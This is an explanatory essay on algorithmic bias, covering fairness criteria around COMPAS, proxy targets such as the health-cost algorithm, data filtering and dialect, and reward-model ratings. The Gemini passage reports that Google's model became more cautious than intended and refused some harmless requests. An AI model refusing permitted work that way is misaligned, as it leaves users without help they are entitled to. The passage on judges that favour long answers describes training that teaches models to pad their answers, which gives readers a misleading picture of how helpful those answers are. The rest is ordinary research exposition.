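In Hedden's example, each person receives a biased coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label stating its chance of landing heads, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well, and the algorithm does not use room assignments.

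| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have closer to a 50% chance of landing heads. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature. The algorithm satisfies only one, calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. He argues that the algorithm is perfectly fair, so none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness.

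Hedden's claim is about predictions, not what people do with them. A court could use fair predictions unfairly, and the best remedy might then be to change the court's policy rather than the algorithm. Hedden also allows that violating one of the ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the example is a special case. Somebody can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly, so a tool like COMPAS has to estimate risk from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally, because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Equal error rates might therefore be necessary for fair predictions about people even if they are unnecessary for coins.

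Hedden's paper has a second version of the example that partly answers this. A perfectly calibrated algorithm scores real borrowers, who are then sent to the two rooms at random. The error rates may differ again, but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. But unlike a randomly assigned room, a person's race can affect where they live, what work they find and how often police stop them, all of which can affect a risk score. Hedden acknowledges the difference but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is logically correct, but it doesn't settle whether unequal error rates are unfair when they result from past injustice.

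Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration, the one criterion that Hedden did not reject. Its defenders often say that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, regardless of group, but everyone belongs to many groups. In ProPublica's data, about 61 percent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with about 48 percent of the women. A judge reading a Black woman's score would therefore estimate her risk differently depending on whether the judge compared her with other Black defendants or with other women. Checking Black women separately would help, but they also differ in age, income and other ways. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor misjudges are themselves a group.

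Calibration can also be very easy to achieve. A screener that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2 would be calibrated within both groups. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would reject all 200 suitable people in group B. Sharad Goel, in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, considers calibration generally desirable but says it does little to guarantee equitable decisions. He also warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For example, a bank that lowers its lending standard for one group may lend to people who cannot repay and leave them in debt.

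In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that nobody thinks a hiring process must be unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and he sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. It seems better to use all these measures as evidence, and to ask what caused a gap and whom it hurts, than to define fairness by any one of them. People can reasonably disagree about the answers, which raises the question of who should choose the standard.

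### Departing from one standard on purpose

Developers who cannot meet every standard may deliberately miss one, as the imagined healthcare developers in the previous section did by altering their training data. Danks and London also suggest in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that developers can sometimes use one bias to cancel another. If raters mark women down by half a point, adding half a point to every woman's rating makes the labels more accurate.

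Other corrections do involve a sacrifice. Suppose the company in the worked example wants to shortlist equal numbers from groups A and B, 500 from each. Group B has only 200 suitable applicants, so at least 300 of its 500 places would go to unsuitable people. The company might still have good reasons to move closer to equal numbers, for instance if it doubts its measure of suitability. But doing so may be illegal. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests for people of different races or sexes.

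Either kind of correction can go wrong if developers misjudge where it is needed. For example, adding half a point to every woman's rating would overcorrect in departments whose raters were already fair.

Google made a mistake of this kind with the image generator in Gemini, its AI assistant. Image generators trained on pictures from the internet often show mostly white men when a user asks for a chief executive, for example. Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers also produced people of several races. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the tuning had failed to account for requests where showing a range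 of people was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Gemini's two standards did not conflict the way the COMPAS standards did. A request for a picture of someone walking a dog leaves the person's race open, so showing a variety of people is still accurate, but a request for a soldier in Hitler's army leaves race much less open. Google could have met both standards by applying the correction only to the first kind of request, and testing a few dozen historical prompts would probably have revealed the problem before release.

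## Bias in the choice of what to predict

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute compared the scores with arrests, although the courts cared about crime. Most AI systems have a similar gap between their purpose and the proxy they predict, because no database directly records who is a good employee, which patients are sick or which answers are helpful.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe this choice using terms from the social sciences. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as teaching ability or socioeconomic status. Operationalizing a construct means choosing a rule for inferring it from things people can observe. One such rule treats income as socioeconomic status, which underestimates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

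The company building the hiring screener might decide that good employees do their work well and don't leave quickly, but use the yes-or-no label "still employed after a year" because the payroll system records it. An excellent engineer who leaves for a rival after ten months would then count as a failure.

The form of a record matters too. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Netflix replacing one-to-five-star ratings with "likes". Rating a film became easier, but a viewer who adored a film and one who mildly enjoyed it now leave the same record.

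### Errors that more data can and cannot remove

More data averages out random errors but not errors that differ by group, such as the half point that raters took off women's scores. Jacobs and Wallach give another example, citing research which found that both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, but that men do so more often and by more. A million profiles would therefore give a precise estimate of the height difference between men and women, but it would be too large.

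Measurement bias, in which features or labels mismeasure some groups, can occur even if every record is accurate. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, a factory monitors one group of workers more closely than another and so records more of that group's mistakes. Each recorded mistake happened, but the counts don't reliably show which group is more careless.

An invented example shows how much damage the choice of what to predict can do. Two groups of patients each have 100 people at every level of medical need from 1 to 10. In group A, each person's yearly medical spending, in thousands of dollars, equals their level of need. In group B, it is only 0.7 times their level of need, because people there find it harder to see a doctor. A clinic predicts everyone's spending perfectly and offers extra care to those whose predicted spending is at least $7,000.

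| Need | Spending in group A | Spending in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.0 (admitted) | 4.9 |
| 8 | 8.0 (admitted) | 5.6 |
| 9 | 9.0 (admitted) | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 (admitted) | 7.0 (admitted) |

The clinic admits people from group A once their need reaches 7, but people from group B only once it reaches 10. It therefore admits 400 patients from group A and 100 from group B, although the two groups are equally ill. More data would not narrow this gap, because the model already predicts spending correctly. The usual checks would find nothing wrong, because everyone with a score of 7 goes on to spend 7, and the scores are perfectly calibrated for spending in both groups.

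A developer who knew the 0.7 figure could divide group B's spending by it, but finding that figure requires a separate measure of need for at least a sample of patients. A developer who has such a measure may do better to predict need directly.

### The health-cost algorithm

Something very similar happened in American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex conditions. Places are limited, so many programmes use commercial software to rank patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, and the patients' later health records.

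The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year, and its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

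At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so the scores were not calibrated by race for health. But the algorithm's task was to predict costs, and it did that well, with scores that were roughly calibrated by race. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

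The bias arose because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, jobs and childcare, and to Black patients' experience of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, presumably because the inputs included each patient's past costs, which reflected the lower spending.

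To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
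| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, however, so an insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients might reasonably keep the old label. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the share of Black patients receiving extra help. That figure comes from a simulation rather than from training on a new label. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill.

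The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the label, to one combining health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

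Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported in 2019 that the manufacturer, Optum, publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. The hospital's own figures weaken this reply. Its doctors had other information, but 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reported that New York regulators told Optum's owner, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it.

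### What changed afterwards

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which draws on work with dozens of organisations, concludes that algorithms built to predict the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that have the right target but predict it poorly for some groups. This conclusion is based on experience rather than a survey, and organisations that ask for help may not be typical. The playbook recommends writing down the ideal target before looking at any data, then comparing it with the variable the algorithm actually predicts. Routine accuracy checks cannot replace this step because they treat the algorithm's own target as the right answer.

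Some researchers have tried to make comparing labels part of an audit. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a statistical method called AEquity. In a sample of 1,024 patients from a set of insurance claims, the method detected a racial difference among high-risk patients when the label was cost, and the difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. The method can compare labels using a small sample, but someone still has to think of the better label and have data on it.

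Changing a model's inputs is another possible response. Milliman, which sells a rival set of risk models, tested its models for racial bias in 2020 with similar measures and noted that they do not use patients' prior costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the health-cost case to study which inputs to include when the label is biased. If people who live far from a clinic see doctors less often but are just as ill, adding distance as an input improves predictions of cost but makes the scores a worse guide to need. Removing such an input can help, but a model that still predicts cost will learn any differences in access to care that its other inputs reflect.

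Practice seems to have changed less than the research. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, report that programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans, still typically select patients by predicted cost or predicted use of hospitals and emergency departments. They also question whether need itself is the right target. A comatose patient on a ventilator has great needs, but a care coordinator can do little to help. Someone who has just started taking insulin may be less ill but benefit more from a coordinator's help.

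Sheth and colleagues followed 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. The switch cut such visits by about 92 per 1,000 months of patient enrolment. The clinics were not chosen at random, and several of the researchers work for the company that provided the care, so the result needs independent confirmation. Predicted benefit is also a proxy. A patient who seldom reaches a hospital when ill has few visits to prevent, so may appear to have little to gain.

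### Questions to ask about a target

Social scientists have long asked whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and whether it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the right thing well enough for its intended use. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and illustrate them with software that rates American teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching ability rarely changes that fast. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents.

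The same questions apply to the hiring screener. Here the construct is "good employee" and the label is "still employed after a year".

| Aspect | General question | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do results stay the same if the construct has not changed? | Would the same people count as good after 11 or 13 months? |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Do managers agree that the people who stayed were good? |
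| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | What about the quality of people's work? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | Did the people who stayed also do well on work samples? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | Does staying mostly reflect a short commute? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Do the people who stayed get fewer customer complaints? |
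| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what is already known about the construct? | Do better-trained teams have more "good" employees? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Will the company favour applicants who have few other offers? |

Suppose the company finds that 90 percent of its strong performers who live nearby stay for a year, but only 63 percent of those who live an hour away. If most of its Black employees live an hour away, using a year's stay as the label understates their ability, much as spending understated need in group B. The company could stop counting departures unrelated to the job, or judge people on samples of their work. Neither label would be perfect, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree.

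*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) doubts that such questions would have caught the health-cost algorithm, arguing that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a sound measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach, however, treat the same case as a clear failure of discriminant and predictive validity. A single overall correlation looks reassuring because cost and illness rise together across all patients. The problem appears only when the analyst compares Black and white patients with equal costs. The questions are therefore most useful when the analyst asks them separately for each group, and asks about need rather than use. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores based on arrests, because they share its main flaw.

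### Helpful answers as a target

Developers of language models face the same problem when they try to measure helpfulness. One common proxy is which of two answers human raters prefer. Another is a score from a second language model, called a judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges, linking random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

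If a judge scores the same answer 8 out of 10 on one run and 6 on the next, averaging several runs will help. But if it favours long answers whatever they contain, averaging will only make that preference clearer, and a model trained on its scores will learn to write long answers. The error could also be larger for some groups of readers. A fluent reader may need only a few extra seconds to get through the padding, while someone reading in a second language may miss the point of the answer, so the same high score would overstate its helpfulness more for the second reader. A developer could test for this by giving people in both groups a task to complete with the model's help and checking whether the judge's scores predict who succeeds.

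When an employer asks a language model to rate how "strong" each applicant is, the employer has also chosen a target, but has left the model to interpret it. The employer can define "strong" in the instructions, for instance as being able to do four listed tasks, and then compare the ratings with how applicants perform on those tasks.

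## Bias in data and in human labels

A company that chooses a sensible target can still build a biased screener, because the model learns from particular people's records and often from other people's judgements of them. Collecting more data corrects some of the resulting faults but reproduces others.

### Historical bias and representation bias

Historical bias arises when data accurately reflect an unjust or outdated state of the world. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. A search engine that showed women in 5 percent of its pictures would have matched the facts, but it might have strengthened the assumption that a chief executive is a man. Google changed its results to show more women. The new results were more biased if the standard is matching the Fortune 500, so anyone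 who defends the change needs a different standard.

Representation bias occurs when the data contain too few examples of some part of the population a system serves. Developers have widely used ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, to train image classifiers. About 45 percent of the photographs came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at several categories, including "bridegroom", on photographs from countries such as Pakistan and India than on those from North America and Western Europe.

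Bias in the data and bias in the labels can each occur without the other. Suppose a company has complete, accurate promotion records for equal numbers of men and women, but its managers mostly promoted men. A model trained on these records will predict fewer promotions for women, even though it has plenty of examples of them.

Now suppose that 5 percent of applicants belong to a minority, and the company draws a random sample of 2,000 applicants. The sample will include about 100 minority applicants and 1,900 others. If 20 percent of each group would do the job well, the company's estimate of that share will typically be off by about 4 percentage points for the minority and 1 point for everyone else. (The typical error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / *n*, where *n* is the number of people.) The model's predictions will be less reliable for the minority, even though the two groups are equally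 suitable and the sampling was fair. To fix this, the company would have to find another 1,800 minority applicants, and its data would no longer be a random sample.

### From the web to the training data

Language models learn largely from web pages, and the people who write web pages are not a random sample of the public. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Most of the sites they could locate were American or British, and the individuals who had their own sites worked mainly in creative and media jobs.

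Some varieties of English barely appear in training data. Many Black Americans speak African American Language (AAL), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 collections of training text for AAL. In one collection, RedPajama, the classifier identified it in 0.007 percent of documents. Even such low figures are probably too high. When three native speakers checked a sample of the texts the classifier had identified in another collection, C4, they found no features of the dialect in more than half. Of the texts that did have such features, they thought about half were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

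Developers then filter the text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that quality filters improved models on nearly all tasks even though they left less text to learn from. Some filters are classifiers that compare each page with text their developers consider good, such as Wikipedia, and drop pages that differ too much. Blocklists drop any page that contains a listed word. Other filters apply rules about length, repetition and symbols. Lucy and colleagues found that one set of rules removed 19 percent of pages from legal websites but 47 percent from women's fashion websites. Pages from shops often list products instead of using full sentences, which may explain much of the gap.

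C4 exists in versions with and without a blocklist of mostly sexual words, so the blocklist's effect can be calculated from the counts that Deas and colleagues report. It cut the whole collection by 8 percent, from 395 million documents to 365 million, and the documents classified as AAL by 37 percent, from about 447,000 to 281,000. Some of the removed text was offensive or stereotyped, and the list's makers intended to remove such text. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAL than mainstream English. Most of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of real AAL conversations than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online, so a less strict filter would not supply much everyday AAL.

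Filters also affect which people the remaining text mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. The table combines their figures for Western and post-colonial people. The blocklist is the one used for C4, and each classifier compares pages with the source named.

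| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Blocklist | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Classifier (pages linked from Reddit) | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The blocklist removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it hardly changed women's share because almost four fifths of the original mentions were of men. The two classifiers raised women's share slightly. The harm filters also removed some women much more often than others. Among Western women, they removed pornographic actors most often.

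Besides equal removal rates, a filter can be judged by whether the text it removes should have been removed. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5 percent of those that filters had flagged. The exact figure should not be generalised, because there were only two judges and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. In a larger set, the C4 blocklist flagged 77 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Both rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary web text, because every sentence in the comparison had already been flagged by at least one of four filters.

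Tools made for English can fail on other languages. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai collection, reports that three programs for identifying a text's language all failed on Thai. A rule that drops pages with fewer than 50 words is also risky, because Thai writers do not put spaces between words and a simple counter may treat a whole sentence as one word. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, keeps the 50-word rule but splits text into words with a method chosen for each language. Even a collection made for a neglected language can leave people out. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) contains Standard Somali but no Maay Maay, another language of Somalia, and according to its documentation, nobody can determine who wrote the pages.

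### How ratings become scores

In post-training, developers also train the model on people's judgements. A rater typically sees a request with two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

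Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores. Suppose A is blunt and B is gentle, and 80 percent of raters choose A. The formula fits best when *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.4. The gap would be the same whether four fifths of the raters always chose A and the rest always chose B, or every rater chose A four times out of five. The scores therefore don't show whether a particular group disagreed. A language model that learns to maximise them will tend to give the blunt answer to everyone, including the people who would have chosen the gentle one.

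### What raters' backgrounds change

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much it matters who the raters are. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same answer differed in 85 percent of cases, although this counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement. Men rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

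The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' or white participants' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' or Black participants' ratings, respectively. The differences were small, about 3 to 5 percentage points, but they show that models pick up raters' standards. The results don't establish whose ratings were better, and the scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments of toxicity or emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'.

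The method of combining ratings mattered more. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 5, 1 and 1, a majority vote records a 1, an average rounds to 2, and a rule that keeps only unanimous ratings discards the answer. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
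| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The last method may have done badly just because it threw away most of the data. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, since both reduce the ratings of an answer to a single label. One person's strong objection shifts an average but not a majority vote, so the outvoted ratings probably contained useful information.

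A cheaper alternative to recruiting a wide range of raters is to ask a language model to rate answers as a member of a missing group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this works. Naming a group moved all of a model's ratings up or down together, and the direction was not reliably related to that group's views. Raising the ratings usually brought them closer to the group's on politeness, where the models had started too low (0.38 on average, against 0.58 for people), but took them further away on offensiveness. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found almost no statistically significant effects from asking reward models to take a group's point of view.

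### Reward models and dialect

A reward model can also misjudge answers because of their dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into African American Language (AAL) using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They then tested 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 picked the better answer less often in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the request was in AAL.

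Rule-based translation can produce unnatural sentences, which might explain part of the drop. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, the results were mixed, and several reward models gave the AAL versions higher scores. But these texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, so they are unlike what reward models usually score.

Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favoured replies in mainstream English even when the request was in AAL. This is less clearly unfair. In a study they cite, AAL speakers found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used AAL than when it used standard English. Users may want a system to understand their dialect without imitating it.

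One likely cause is that the raters' data contain little AAL, but that does not explain everything. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated words and word fragments found only in AAL than to those found only in standard English. But they gave lower scores to full passages of reasoning written in AAL, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. A test on single words could therefore suggest that a reward model favours AAL speakers even though it gives their longer answers lower scores.

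### When more data helps

Whether more data helps depends on the fault and on where the new data come from.

| Fault | More data from the same source | A better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample contains few people from a small group | Helps slowly: four times as much data halves the typical error | Collect extra examples from that group |
| The source leaves out a dialect or a region | Does not help | Find another source |
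| The text caricatures a group | Repeats the caricature | Use text by members of the group, with their consent |
| Accurate records describe an unjust past | Repeats the past more exactly | Decide what the model should do instead, then change the target or the data |
| Raters share a prejudice | Repeats the prejudice | Recruit other raters, or check ratings against people's actual performance |

A developer can tell some of these faults apart with a small experiment. If the model's error rate for a group keeps falling as the developer adds examples of that group, the data probably had too few of them. If the error rate levels off well above that of other groups, something other than the number of examples is at fault. The test can mislead if the labels are faulty, as they were for the health-cost algorithm.

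### What data cannot explain

Bias may depend on the model as well as its training data, so clean data alone might not produce an unbiased model. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), researchers gave several language models further training on books and found similar patterns of bias in all of them, which they attributed mainly to the books. But the same training made Gemini mention Christianity and Islam more often and Llama 3 mention them less.

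A stronger test is to train different models on identical ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) first studied ten existing reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma preferred words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

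They then trained reward models from both Gemma and Llama, using the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings. The difference narrowed at first, but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In further experiments, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Gemma and Llama, but did not close the gap between either of them and a third model, Qwen. The raters' choices cannot explain a difference between two reward models that learned from the same choices.

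Different pretraining text may well explain why Gemma and Llama differ, since Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models. But those models also differ in size and design, and the experiment does not separate these causes. Pretraining text also cannot explain the results of Ali and colleagues, who got very different reductions in toxicity from one set of ratings by combining them in different ways. Training can also add to a bias in the data. Even when the data is clean, someone has to choose a standard, as the image search for "CEO" illustrates.

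The starting model limits what a developer can fix late in the process. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, a report on a Stanford workshop, raises the worry that consulting a wider public during fine-tuning may come too late to remove biases from pretraining. The reward-model experiments partly support this, since extra ratings reduced the inherited differences but did not always remove them. An employer that adapts a language model with a few thousand ratings from carefully chosen recruiters should therefore test the finished screener rather than assume it has adopted the recruiters' standards.

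## Bias from training choices and from tests

Two models trained on the same data can have different biases, because their developers may make different choices about how to fit the data and which errors to tolerate. Whether anyone notices the difference depends on how they test the models.

### One model for groups that differ

Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups in which the same inputs mean different things. Suppose a blood marker helps to predict the risk of a complication. In 80 percent of patients, each extra point on the marker raises risk by one point, a slope of +1. In the other 20 percent, each extra point lowers risk by one point, a slope of −1. The marker has the same average and the same spread in both groups. A developer fits a single straight line to everyone by least squares, the standard method, which makes the average squared error as small as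 possible. Because the marker's average and spread are equal across the groups, the fitted slope is the average of the two true slopes, weighted by group size:

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

The line's slope is wrong for both groups and has the wrong sign for the smaller one. For a patient 10 points above average on the marker, the line predicts 6 points of extra risk. The correct prediction is 10 points of extra risk in the larger group and 10 points less risk than average in the smaller one, so the line ranks the smaller group's lowest-risk patients as its highest-risk.

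Nothing is wrong with these data. Adding more patients from the same source would leave the slope at 0.6. The usual fix for unbalanced data, recruiting extra patients until the groups are equal in size, would reduce the slope to zero. The model would then make no use of a marker that predicts risk perfectly within each group. The result also depends on what the developer sets the training program to minimise. The table gives the error for a patient 10 points above average.

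| What training minimises | Slope | Error in the larger group | Error in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | +0.6 | 4 | 16 |
| Average absolute error | +1 | 0 | 20 |
| Error in whichever group does worse | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average squared error, with a line for each group | +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model of diabetic complications may not be the best one for any group, even if all groups are equally common in the data. Words can also mean different things in different groups. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* describes a project on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Some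 phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

When each group gets its own model, a small group may have too few examples to train one well. Suresh and Guttag point to methods that learn some parts of a model from all groups' data and let other parts vary by group.

### Withholding the group label

The last row of the table requires the developer to know which group each patient belongs to. Many developers instead delete sex or race from the inputs, hoping that a model cannot discriminate by traits it is not given. The health-cost algorithm and COMPAS both left out race but still produced the racial gaps described earlier.

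A label can still influence a model after it is deleted from the training data, as an invented example shows. Half of a company's past applicants are women, and raters took half a point off every woman's rating. Career breaks appear on 60 percent of women's résumés and 10 percent of men's, and have no bearing on how well people work. The company removes applicants' sex from the data and trains a model on the ratings. Six in seven applicants with a break are women, so that group's ratings are about 0.43 points too low on average. Only four in thirteen applicants without a break are women, so that group's ratings are about 0.15 points too low on average. The model therefore learns to deduct about 0.27 points for a career break.

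With the label deleted, women score on average 0.14 points less than equally able men, instead of 0.5. But men who took breaks now lose points too, and each additional input that differs between the sexes, such as hobbies or job titles, lets the model reproduce more of the original gap.

Deleting the label can also rule out a better correction. If the company had left sex in the training data, the model could have attributed the half-point penalty to sex and none of it to career breaks. The company could then have removed the penalty by scoring every applicant as if they were of the same sex. This works fully only because the raters treated all women alike. Without the labels, a company also can't compare error rates for men and women. Keeping the labels in a separate file for testing makes that comparison possible without giving them to the model.

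The law also matters here. Suresh and Guttag think that predictions independent of group membership may make sense in hiring, where it is illegal to base decisions on gender or ethnicity, but not in medicine, where both can help doctors understand a patient's symptoms. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* describes some of these situations as a forced choice between two biases. A model that uses legally protected information departs from a legal standard, but if that information is informative, ignoring it departs from a statistical standard. In the marker example, deleting the group label returns the slope to 0.6.

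### Rare cases and smaller models

Most training minimises average error, and rare cases contribute little to that average. Suppose 2 percent of the applicants a model screens come from the armed forces, and it misjudges half of them. Correcting all of those mistakes would raise overall accuracy by one percentage point. Raising accuracy from 90 to 92 percent among everyone else would add almost two. If the model can't do both, training will favour the second improvement.

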